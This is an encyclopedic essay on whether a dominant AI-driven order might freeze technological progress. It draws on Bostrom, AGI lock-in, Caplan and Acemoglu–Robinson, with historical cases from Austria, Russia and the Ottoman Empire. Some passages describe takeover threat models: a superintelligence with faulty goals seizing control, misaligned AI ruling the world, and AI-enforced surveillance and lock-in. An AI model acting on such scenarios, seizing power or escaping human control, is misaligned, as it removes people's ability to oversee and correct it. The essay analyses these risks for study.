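# Technological stagnation and divergence under a dominant AI-driven order

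## What it would mean for progress to freeze under an AI-driven order

Technological stagnation under an AI-driven order is a hypothetical outcome in which advanced artificial intelligence, or the people who control it, comes to dominate the world, and technology in human societies that do not run on AI stops improving, improves more slowly or falls further and further behind. Philosophers have discussed similar scenarios since at least 2002. The subject also draws on much older questions about why some societies stopped inventing and why others never adopted inventions within their reach.

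Progress can "freeze" in three ways. A society may stop inventing, stop adopting what others invent, or keep inventing and adopting but fall behind a leader that moves faster. One of these can happen without the others. A small country that invents almost nothing can keep improving for generations by importing machines and methods, so it would hardly matter if the country stopped inventing while the imports continued. If the imports stopped, the country would have to depend on its own few inventors.

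### The terms

A dominant order is a single power, either people ruling through AI or an AI system itself, that no rival can contest. A pre-AI society is a human society whose economy and government do not run on advanced AI. It may have chosen to live that way, the dominant order may have denied it access to advanced AI, or it may lack the means to adopt it. Because the term describes how a society works, a pre-AI society could exist a century after the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

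The frontier is the most advanced technology in use anywhere. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from where it was invented to other places and users, and the adoption lag is the time between an invention and its first use in a given country. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) defines technology broadly as all useful information that people can pass on through culture, including language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors. He prefers "technological development" to "progress" because greater capability need not make life better. A frozen society is therefore not necessarily miserable, and one whose machines have stopped improving may still be improving its institutions.

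Stagnation is absolute when a society's own technology stops improving, and relative when that technology improves but falls ever further behind the leader's. Suppose a single index could measure technology, and a leader and a pre-AI society both start at 100. The leader improves by 5 per cent a year and the pre-AI society, if it improves at all, by 1 per cent. Fifty years later the positions are roughly these:

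| Case | Leader | Pre-AI society | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative stagnation only | 1,147 | 164 | 7 times |
| Absolute and relative stagnation | 1,147 | 100 | 11.5 times |
| Absolute stagnation only (everyone stops) | 100 | 100 | none |

In the first case, people are better equipped than their grandparents were but have only reached a level that the leader passed in year ten. In the second, they have gained nothing. The gap is large in both cases, so an outsider who looked only at its size could easily mistake one for the other. In the third case, a power halts all technological progress, including its own, so stagnation is complete but there is no gap.

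A single index of progress is too crude, because a society might stop advancing in weapons and computing while its medicine keeps improving. A dominant order that cared only about its own safety might want that outcome.

### Where the question comes from

Bostrom (2002) described an early version of this idea in *Existential Risks*. He sorted the disasters that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects into four kinds. He called one kind "crunches", in which human life continues but never develops much beyond its present condition. One possible cause was a misguided world government, such as a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that came to dominate the world and then used advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt. He gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example. He added that a static society might not need a world government, because many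 regions have great trouble building institutions that support growth, and in many places progress has stood still or gone backwards for long periods.

The same paper also warns that if a small group controlled the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and chose its goals, the resulting world might reflect only that group's peculiar values. Bostrom does not class this as a crunch, because technology in such a world advances very far, though people lose most of the good they could have done with it. A freeze under an AI-driven order would combine the wish to stop progress from the earlier scenario with the superintelligence from this one.

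He thought a crunch was unlikely, and much less probable than outright extinction. He advised readers to keep it in mind without letting it dominate their thinking, but wrote that a substantial slowdown in technological and economic development would be a reason to reassess the risk. His ranking was subjective and not based on a calculation.

Four years later, Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) supplied the concept that most later discussion uses. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The idea is much broader than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces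 on everyone else. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. A dominant order is roughly a singleton that came about through superior power rather than general agreement.

The concept matters for technology because a singleton has no neighbours. Bostrom observes that when one state stagnates in a divided world, competitors may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, foreign technology may filter in, and the sight of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of these limits on the damage would operate on a bad singleton. A shorter 2009 essay, also titled *The Future of Humanity*, puts the historical half of the argument in terms of growth: when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they were strong enough to invade it or force it to reform.

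Without rivals, nothing outside the order could end a halt in progress once it began, but the absence of rivals doesn't explain why a halt would begin. Bostrom himself warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid and unimaginative, as people often think large bureaucracies are. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within itself to protect against stagnation. Anyone who expects a freeze therefore still has to identify a motive for it, or a mechanism that could cause it without one.

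### Permanent stagnation and technological maturity

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the fullest classification of existential risks. It defines them as risks that threaten either the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential, and divides them into four classes: human extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity; flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and cannot be repaired; and subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects that are later permanently ruined.

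Technological maturity means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilization could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build artificial minds. It would have few important inventions left to make.

Permanent stagnation has three subclasses.

- In an unrecovered collapse, the world loses much of its present capability and never regains it. Bostrom thinks a collapsed civilization would probably be able to rebuild, so this scenario needs a special reason why it could not, such as the permanent destruction of some critical resource.
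- Plateauing means that progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. His example is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, and he mentions ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation as techniques that might make its overthrow impossible.
- Recurrent collapse is a very long cycle of ruin and recovery. It requires a cause strong enough to bring down global civilization every time, too weak to kill everyone, and able to return however hard each new civilization tries to learn from the last.

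Plateauing is the subclass that an AI-driven order could bring about deliberately, and it is closest to the ordinary meaning of a freeze. Bostrom thinks modern rates of change make a plateau seem unlikely. He also thinks that the longer the period considered, the more likely a plateau is to end, through either advance or decline.

People living through a technological plateau could easily mistake it for technological maturity, because in both cases decades pass without an important invention. The difference is how much was still possible, and they may have no way to find that out. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He grants that it may be false,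 because some capabilities might stay out of reach however long people tried. If it is even roughly true, though, important invention will end only when people run out of important things to invent or stop trying.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes machines, and he counts a civilization as mature if it could quickly develop and deploy the relevant technologies, even if it never does. A world in which an AI system can build almost anything that physics allows, while every human community lives with the tools of 2020, would therefore count as mature rather than permanently stagnant. It might count as a flawed realization, but that is a judgement about value. Because his classification depends on the most capable part of civilization, an argument that permanent stagnation is unlikely gives little reassurance that pre-AI societies will keep advancing.

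### Who might bring it about

"AI takes over and progress stops" runs together at least four possible agents, and they would not freeze the same things.

An AI system might act on goals of its own. Bostrom considers the case in which programmers give a superintelligence faulty goals and it takes over and carries them out. Those goals might have nothing to do with human technology. The system might restrict the few human activities that could threaten it and ignore the rest, or human inventors might lose the land and energy they work with. It might also resemble a machine singleton Bostrom describes, which only enforces certain background conditions and is almost undetectable in daily life. The machine's own technology could continue to advance whatever happened to human technology, so a gap would probably open between the two.

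A small group might rule through AI. Rulers have always had to work through other people, whose aims often differ from their own. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that, with AGI, machines could do every task an institution's survival depends on. That would remove one of the usual limits on what rulers can demand, and it is part of the argument for lock-in, the idea that some feature of the world could become very likely to persist for a very long time. The group's policy on technology would depend on its goals and fears, and it could well keep using technologies that it forbids to others.

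A state or bloc of states might gain a lead too large for anyone to challenge, through economic weight as much as through arms. Bostrom expects that an agency with a decisive lead could use its superiority to keep others from catching up, especially in areas essential to its security. The leader still has strong reasons to keep inventing. Outsiders fall behind, but they stop advancing altogether only if the controls reach well beyond weapons or if they depend on imports they can no longer get.

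Finally, progress could freeze without a conqueror if governments agreed to restrain technology because they considered some of it too dangerous. Bostrom imagines a discovery that is easy to make, extremely destructive and impossible to defend against. He concedes that coordination strong enough to protect the whole world from it would create a risk of permanent stagnation. Such an agreement could leave everyone at the same technological level, as in the table's third case.

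A deliberate halt to progress would also be hard to achieve. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom lists what anyone who predicts one has to explain: how enough people come to want it, how it reaches every country and underground movement, and how it lasts for tens of thousands of years. They must also explain how the surveillance or mind control that enforces the halt could avoid changing human life so deeply that it no longer counts as stagnation. A freeze that lasted a few generations and was confined to pre-AI societies would require much less than this global, permanent halt.

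### How far AI had come by late 2026

No dominant order exists, and competition among AI developers was close in late 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, respectively, within ten days that November, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in the same period. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted twelve major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November.

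Which AI model leads depends on the test. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi notes that Fable 5.2, at its most expensive setting, comes first on an index from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, but that the top models tie at 62 at a more reasonable setting. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law, but rates it poor at software engineering. According to thezvi, the same model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. It is still some way short of doing every task as well as a person. He also thinks the field is approaching the automation of AI research, which could quickly change these results, so a close race in one month is weak evidence about who might pull away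 later.

No dominant AI-driven order exists to study, so the evidence has to come from theory, economic models and historical analogy. The conclusions depend heavily on the choice of analogy. Severini (2025) contends that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily as disagreements about the machines. Researchers can measure some parts of the question, such as how long countries took to adopt earlier inventions or what followed when a ruler banned one. History is least helpful for judging what would happen without outsiders. Bostrom notes that every recorded collapse was local and that other societies were there to carry on. Rulers who held technology back also left other societies free to continue, since none of them governed the whole world.

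## Why a dominant power might halt technology, and whether it could

A power with no rivals could stop inventing without being overtaken, but it would still need a reason to stop. Writers on the subject have mostly proposed two reasons. New technology might change the power's own goals, or it might enable someone to destroy civilization. The first concern would lead a power to stop its own research, while the second would lead it mainly to restrict other people's.

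### Halting technology to protect a goal

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue one goal for millions of years, provided the institution could store the goal without losing detail, build AI systems that carried it out faithfully, and defend itself against everyone else.

Storage is the easiest part. Writing preserves too little, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by new technology. An institution with AGI could preserve a whole mind, artificial or copied from a human brain, and consult it about hard cases. Digital error correction would keep the stored mind accurate. In the simplest version, the institution keeps several copies and trusts the majority. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of recording a given bit wrongly, a majority of three copies is wrong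 about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Computers can protect a calculation in the same way, by repeating each step on different machines and using the most common answer. A calculation that would normally take *w* operations then takes roughly *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is enormous. These methods fail if one event damages every copy, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world.

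A dominant institution would also need AI systems aligned with its goal, meaning that they pursue it competently and fail only by accident, never by trying to defeat it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this in very capable systems. Finnveden and his co-authors think the institution would face an easier version of the problem than developers who have to compete, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough for its purposes and it could examine each system at length without competitors hurrying it.

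An aligned system might not stay aligned, though. Error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but the program can still learn something that changes its goals. This value drift is a particular danger if an AI system's goals are mixed up with its other beliefs and habits, as people's seem to be. To limit this, the institution could frequently reset its systems to a state it had already tested. Before an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and compare their judgements.

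Some questions might still divide the copies or make them doubt the founding principles. A very cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from those questions, which at the extreme would end progress in philosophy. It could go further and halt all technological and social progress, so that its AI systems would never have to apply the old goal to a situation the founders had not considered.

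A halt of this kind would begin with the dominant order, because it has the AI systems that might drift. Pre-AI societies would have to stop too if their inventions could create unfamiliar situations. The gap between them and the order would remain but stop growing.

*AGI and Lock-in* presents the halt as an extreme option and does not predict it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that purely technological progress would cause much drift, and they think milder precautions could more likely than not eliminate it in practice. Still, they are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because this would require no growth or invention. They mention one drawback, which is that an institution that stopped too early might never be able to leave Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years. This would not matter to a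 ruler who cared only about the next ten thousand years.

### Would a secure power need a halt?

To stay dominant, an institution might only have to keep others from having weapons of mass destruction, reaching similar economic or military strength, or settling space without authorization. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if loyal AI systems did the institution's essential work, it would have little need even to censor ideas, since a hostile public could not threaten it.

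This weakens the case for a general halt. An institution that secure could let people improve their crops, medicines and most of their machines, and the more secure it was, the less a halt would add to its safety. But security would also make a halt less risky, because no competitor could take advantage of it. A secure power might therefore stop progress for religious reasons, or because its founders disliked change. The argument gives no basis for estimating how likely such founders are.

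AI itself is the main exception. The institution might rely on AI systems that were less capable than they could be but had more stable goals, in which case better AI controlled by others would threaten it. It would also struggle to check AI systems more capable than those it used to check them, a problem it could avoid by never improving its AI. Both are reasons to freeze only AI, but a freeze would also hold back most other fields, because AI that could do research would presumably speed them up.

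If alignment fails, Finnveden and his co-authors expect that misaligned AI systems would probably rule the world, and they leave open whether stable institutions could exist in such a world. Human rulers could no longer count on machines to enforce a halt. The AI systems that replaced them might try to protect their own goals from drift, but we can't infer from this what they would do about human medicine or farming. If people could align AI only up to a certain level of ability, a dominant institution would have a strong reason not to build AI beyond that level. Uncertainty about alignment therefore supports a ban on more capable AI more clearly than a halt to all technology.

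The arguments so far concern what is feasible. *AGI and Lock-in* gives one reason to expect that society will eventually settle into some stable state, which is that even a small yearly chance of doing so adds up. If the chance were 0.1 per cent a year, the cumulative probability would be 63 per cent after a thousand years and more than 99 per cent after five thousand. But the yearly chance need not stay constant, and the stable state might be a democracy that still does excellent scientific research.

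Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) approaches the same question by considering what makes a society hard to preserve. It defends one of the less developed parts of his case that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He argues that past rulers could not preserve their societies because leaders died, new generations replaced old ones, governments could not monitor everything and natural events intervened. Many governments also wanted to improve things. He thinks advanced technology could weaken all of these sources of change, but is less sure that it would weaken competition between societies. Such competition led Japan, which had almost entirely suppressed guns, to begin rearming after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

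Karnofsky suggests that unless competition between societies ends, the most productive and aggressive ones might come to dominate, so a power that halted its own technology would be taking a serious risk. Competition could end if the first developer of advanced AI turned a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress, if the major powers divided up space, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky calls his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and is far from confident in the later one.

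His point about improvement also bears on when a halt might come, since governments may become more willing to keep things as they are once there is little left to improve. Such a halt would come near technological maturity, after enormous advances, and people living under it could have far better technology than anyone has today.

### Halting technology to prevent a catastrophe

The safety motive applies even to rulers who have no fixed vision of society. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and once invented, a technology cannot be uninvented.

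Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve the gravest coordination problems between states. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is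 false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
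| 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts, and the harm adds up | A climate far more sensitive to greenhouse gases | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger that its users overlook | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Greater caution, if others follow |

Huemer (2020) argues that Soviet-bloc states kept crime very low by spying on everyone, but that their poverty and oppression vastly outweighed this benefit. He adds that the comparison depends on how much harm one criminal can do. Until now, a terrorist could kill thousands of people at most, and only governments could kill more. If technology gives individuals the same power, freedom becomes harder to defend on grounds of safety alone.

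Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as a response to the urn. Invention would have to more or less stop everywhere, which he considers unrealistic, and success would itself amount to permanent stagnation. He prefers differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Researchers could, for instance, choose not to work on laser methods of enriching uranium that would make bombs easier to build. This could delay the danger, but it isn't a lasting solution where defence is much harder than attack. Changing people's motives wouldn't do much against the first type of vulnerability either. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might cut that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since one person may be enough.

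That leaves policing and global governance. To show what intensive policing could involve, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to human officers. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes surveillance that could be much more intensive, with a human-level AI watching each person all the time. In 2022, $10 an hour rented about as much computing power as a human brain uses, or more. At that price, constant surveillance would cost nearly $88,000 per person per year, more than 600 times Bostrom's figure. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. At those rates, the cost would fall to Bostrom's figure in 11 to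 36 years, though AGI might shorten that. Either system could make a ban on a particular weapon enforceable. A general halt would be harder to enforce, because the watchers would have to recognize every technical improvement, even to a plough or a loom.

Bostrom concludes that very effective policing and global governance together would protect against most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue scientific and technological development. This greatly weakens the safety argument for a general halt, because a power strong enough to stop invention everywhere would already have most of what it needed to allow invention and intercept dangerous uses. Type 0 vulnerabilities are the hardest case, since surveillance can't reveal a danger that nobody has noticed, and an extremely cautious power might halt research for that reason.

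He also observes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single dominant superpower could provide the necessary governance by imposing a scheme on everyone else. He does not claim that this would be desirable overall. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, it might never let anyone try an alternative.

### Why a totalitarian world state could afford to stagnate

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan develops an argument he had outlined in a 2005 Econlib post, that a totalitarian regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. He reasons that while free societies exist, the regime must either expose potential successors to demoralizing outside influences or fall dangerously behind. According to Caplan, Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

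A world government would remove the pressure to keep up with rivals. A totalitarian one could keep its officials away from unsettling ideas without falling behind, so it would have less reason to tolerate discoveries that challenged its doctrine. It would also have good reason to distrust technologies that helped people share information or organize.

Such a regime would presumably still want some technology, especially anything that helps it solve the problem of succession, which is Caplan's great technological fear. Longer life might help, but the evidence for its importance is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* reports a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing disappeared. Most dictators evidently fall for other reasons. An AI system that kept the founder's goals and ran the security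 forces would protect the regime against more of these threats than a longer lifespan would.

In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. The estimate covers only the government's emergence and survival, and such a government might keep inventing. His political warning matters more here: people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing the way for something worse.

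### Whether a limited ban would stay limited

Bostrom uses alternative history to show how a narrow ban can spread. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in the 1930s that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The United States bans nuclear research outside secure government laboratories and closes university physics departments. The dismissed physicists work out why, the secret leaks, and scientists abroad discover it independently. After several cities burn, governments ban glass production, seize batteries, raid homes and execute people caught with forbidden equipment. In this scenario, which Bostrom calls the optimistic version, an attempt to suppress one weapon ends most use of glass and electricity.

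Real nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Governments can therefore control those materials without restricting common ones such as glass. Nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, more than seventy years after the first bombs, so control had been incomplete, but it had not required broad restrictions on physics. A ban is easier to keep narrow when the dangerous technology depends on something scarce. If all the ingredients are common, a government must either watch people closely or restrict much more.

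*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a political reason for bans to spread. A world state charged with preventing catastrophe must first keep its power, and a static society is easier to control than a growing one. The essay cites feudal Europe, where a rising class of merchants and industrialists demanded influence at the expense of the old landholders. A world state could use its authority over dangerous inventions to suppress anything that might produce a similar challenge, but it would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. The gap between the state and its subjects would widen as they stagnated and its means of control improved.

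This applies less to a state that no longer needs its people. New economic groups can bargain when rulers depend on their money or work. A state that ran entirely on loyal AI would have less to fear from them, so it would have less reason to widen its bans. The risk of wider bans seems greatest during a transition, when a government has gained strong surveillance but still relies on human taxpayers and soldiers.

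The essay also challenges the idea that slower progress is safer. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, pursuing many lines of research at once improves the chance of finding it in time, and faster research shortens any dangerous period before it is found. For example, vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could counter an engineered disease. A ruler who stopped all research would give up new defences against dangers that already exist.

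Replies to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* questioned its account of Bostrom. One commenter said that it exaggerated his recommendations and treated him as an advocate of positions he had only analysed. The commenter agreed that dangerous biotechnology has many possible countermeasures, and thought Bostrom would too, but objected that he had assumed a technology of the first type in the table for illustration.

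Even with this correction, Bostrom and the essay disagree about antidotes. Bostrom allows that attack might keep its advantage over defence even at technological maturity, while the essay assumes that a mature civilization would be safe. Counting past inventions cannot settle this, because none of them was a black ball. I would not put much weight on the essay's suggestion of at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones.

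 The same silence in the record also makes it hard to show that a halt would be necessary.

### Pausing one technology

Unlike a general freeze, an agreement to slow or pause AI would restrict one technology, perhaps only until researchers could show that further work was safe, and would leave farming, medicine and most engineering free to advance. It would address a problem Bostrom describes, in which the leading developer in a race to build superintelligence may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. No developer could safely wait alone, even though all of them might prefer to wait. A person can accept this argument without wanting to slow technology in general.

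AI is unusual because it could speed up research in so many other fields. A long pause might therefore mean much less progress outside computing. Even so, human researchers would carry on as before, so research would continue without the speedup. A pause would also delay AGI, the technology that could make a permanent halt enforceable.

The stagnation objection is mainly about enforcement. Caplan's warning applies to any agreement that a world authority must enforce, because the authority could outlast the danger or find new things to forbid. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* adds that imprecise rules also restrict useful related technologies, and that the most dangerous users are the least likely to obey. For example, a ban on laser enrichment of uranium would probably stop companies such as GE and Hitachi from using it for nuclear power, but would have much less effect on North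 Korea or Iran.

The risk of stagnation depends on the terms of the pause. Inspectors who visit a limited number of large computing sites have far less power over ordinary life than a system that watches everyone. An agreement between independent states also leaves rivals in place, and any of them could withdraw if the restrictions spread too far. That freedom protects against stagnation but makes the pause less reliable, since a state could also withdraw to race ahead.

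## Why rulers block new technology at home

Rulers who held technology back in the past seem to have feared that an invention might make them lose power, a more ordinary worry than the corruption of a goal or the end of civilization. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, call this the political replacement effect and model it. They count institutions as technology too, so a ruler who refuses to reform the courts is also blocking technology.

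A ruler would normally welcome an innovation that made his subjects richer, because he could tax the gain. But he may block one that threatens his hold on power, because he can tax only while he rules and nobody can credibly promise to compensate him afterwards. The innovation may, for example, enrich a rival group, which then spends its money on a bid for power. It may also make rebellion harder to predict. A king who knows which two of his ten provinces are rebellious can station half his army in each. If new industry might make any of the ten rebel, he can station only a tenth in each.

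A simplified rule, which leaves out most of the model, is that a ruler blocks an innovation when

rise in the chance of replacement × value of holding power > revenue gained.

Suppose holding power is worth 100 to the ruler and the innovation would bring him 10. If it raises his chance of losing power by 0.02, the expected loss is 2 and he adopts it. If it raises that chance by 0.2, the expected loss is 20 and he blocks it, although the country would be richer with it. He breaks even at a rise of 0.1.

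### Why security and competition can both favour adoption

In the full model, a new technology multiplies output, and so tax revenue, by α. Citizens see whether the ruler has adopted it and replace him if they would do better under someone else. Any newcomer adopts the technology at once. The ruler's advantage as the incumbent is μ, and γ measures how much larger that advantage is if he leaves everything as it was. He keeps power with probability ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks, with both figures limited to the range from 0 to 1. The last term reflects the citizens' wish for the gain he is refusing them. Within that range, he adopts if

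α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

The table uses α = 1.1 and γ = 3, chosen only for illustration. Each payoff is the chance of keeping power multiplied by output, which is 1.1 with the new technology and 1 without it.

| Incumbent's advantage (μ) | Keeps power if he adopts | Keeps power if he blocks | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopt |
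| 0.1 | 60% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.70 | Block |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 0.88 | 1.00 | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopt |

A ruler with no advantage adopts the technology because his subjects are more likely to remove him if he refuses. A ruler with an advantage of 0.5 adopts it because nobody can remove him either way and adoption brings in extra tax. With these numbers, a ruler benefits from blocking only when his advantage is between about 0.08 and 0.41. In that range, he has power worth protecting and some reason to think that adoption would endanger it.

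A foreign threat makes blocking riskier, because a backward country is easier to conquer. Suppose that a foreign power would conquer a ruler with probability 0.2 if he blocked and 0.12 if he adopted. The payoffs of the ruler with an advantage of 0.1 fall to 0.56 from blocking and 0.58 from adopting, so he now adopts. The ruler with an advantage of 0.3 still blocks, but only narrowly, with payoffs of 0.80 from blocking and 0.77 from adopting.

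Acemoglu and Robinson also consider income that comes with power but does not grow with technology, such as what a landed elite extracts from serfs. This income raises the value of holding power without raising the gain from innovation, so it makes rulers more likely to block new technology. A skilled workforce makes them less likely to do so, because it makes new industry more productive.

### Railways and revolution in Austria and Russia

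Francis I of Austria rejected plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", a phrase Acemoglu and Robinson quote from the historian Jerome Blum. His officials opposed large factories because they thought an industrial working class would spread revolutionary ideas. Before the Crimean War, the Russian government similarly feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities, railways would let them move about, and education would turn people against the monarchy. After Russia lost the war, Alexander II freed the serfs and began building railways on a large scale. Rapid industrialization followed, and so did unrest in the cities and the revolution of 1905, so the earlier fears had some basis.

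British landowners, by contrast, could rely on the House of Lords to protect their interests and gave up power over about a century. The Prussian case is more informative because the same class changed its mind. Prussia's landed nobility, the Junkers, opposed factories in the east during the first half of the nineteenth century. They became more favourable after the 1850s, as they allied with industrialists and gained a secure place in the new political institutions. This fits the model, although the revolutions of 1848 and competition from British and French industry may also have helped change their minds.

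The evidence that these rulers were afraid is fairly direct. It is harder to show how much their fear held their countries back. Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of manufacturing per head, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100:

| Country | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Italy | 8 | 10 | 26 |
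| Spain | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |

Austria-Hungary was only slightly behind Germany in 1860. Most of the gap opened later, after the Austrian government began to promote industry. Decades without railways or good schools may have done delayed damage, but given this timing, it is hard to treat blocking as the main cause. Italy and Spain, for which the paper offers no account of blocking, finished below Austria-Hungary. Estimates of GDP per head put Austria even closer to Germany in 1913, at 76 against 86, but they cover only Austria, the richest part of the empire.

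The paper also lacks an independent measure of how secure each ruler was. Under its theory, a highly entrenched ruler should have adopted railways. An absolute emperor could easily be classed as highly entrenched, so it is tempting to infer from his refusal that he was insecure. The French Revolution gives some separate reason to think that Francis felt unsafe. Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical readings "necessarily speculative" and ask for statistical tests. They also treat the change in Austrian policy after 1848 as a response to an external threat, which fits badly because the 1848 revolution happened inside the empire.

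### Guilds and other vested interests

An older explanation is that people whose income depends on the existing technology use their influence to keep out something better. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and the economist Mancur Olson both developed this idea. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) mentions the scribes' guild of Paris, which delayed the printing press there for 20 years. In England, the Stationers' Company held a monopoly on printing and obstructed some uses of the press, sometimes violently.

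Acemoglu and Robinson argue that lost income doesn't explain why a group blocks an innovation unless the group also expects to lose power. They reason that a group strong enough to stop an innovation could instead allow it and take a share of the gains, provided the group stayed strong afterwards. British landowners accepted industry even though it reduced the value of their land. Mokyr observed that the landowners contributed little to the Industrial Revolution but did not resist it.

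The objection is convincing for a ruling class, which sets taxes, but less so for a guild of scribes, who had no obvious way to claim a share of a printer's profits. Still, a guild usually needs a government to enforce a ban, and a government that profits from the new technology has little reason to help for long. Vested interests therefore seem to explain delays of a few decades better than a lasting freeze, unless the ruler depends on them.

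### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

The delay was much longer in the Ottoman Empire. Gutenberg introduced his press in Mainz in 1450, but nobody in Istanbul officially printed a book in Ottoman Turkish until 1729. Coşgel and colleagues argue that the sultans restricted printing because it threatened their legitimacy. People pay taxes more readily when they accept a ruler's right to govern, and the sultans owed much of that acceptance to the ulema, or religious scholars. The ulema taught mainly by word of mouth, so printed books would have weakened their hold on learning and made their support worth less to the sultan. Rulers in Western Europe already depended less on the Church when printing arrived, and more than 110 presses were operating there by 1480.

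In this account, a ruler can permit some uses of a technology and forbid others. Suppose that unrestricted use would quadruple taxable output, but that the ruler's share of output shrinks as he permits more. In one version, his revenue is proportional to θe^(−θ/2), where θ is output relative to its present level. His revenue peaks when output doubles, at about 21 per cent above its present level, so he permits no further uses. Permitting every use would leave his revenue about 11 per cent below its present level. If his share shrank more than twice as fast, he would permit no new uses.

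The Ottoman sultans adopted firearms quickly, so their resistance to other technologies is hard to blame on a general dislike of novelty. They first encountered guns in the 1380s, and within a few decades they had begun to arm the janissaries, their standing infantry, with them. Guns helped the army conquer territory, and soldiers also collected taxes.

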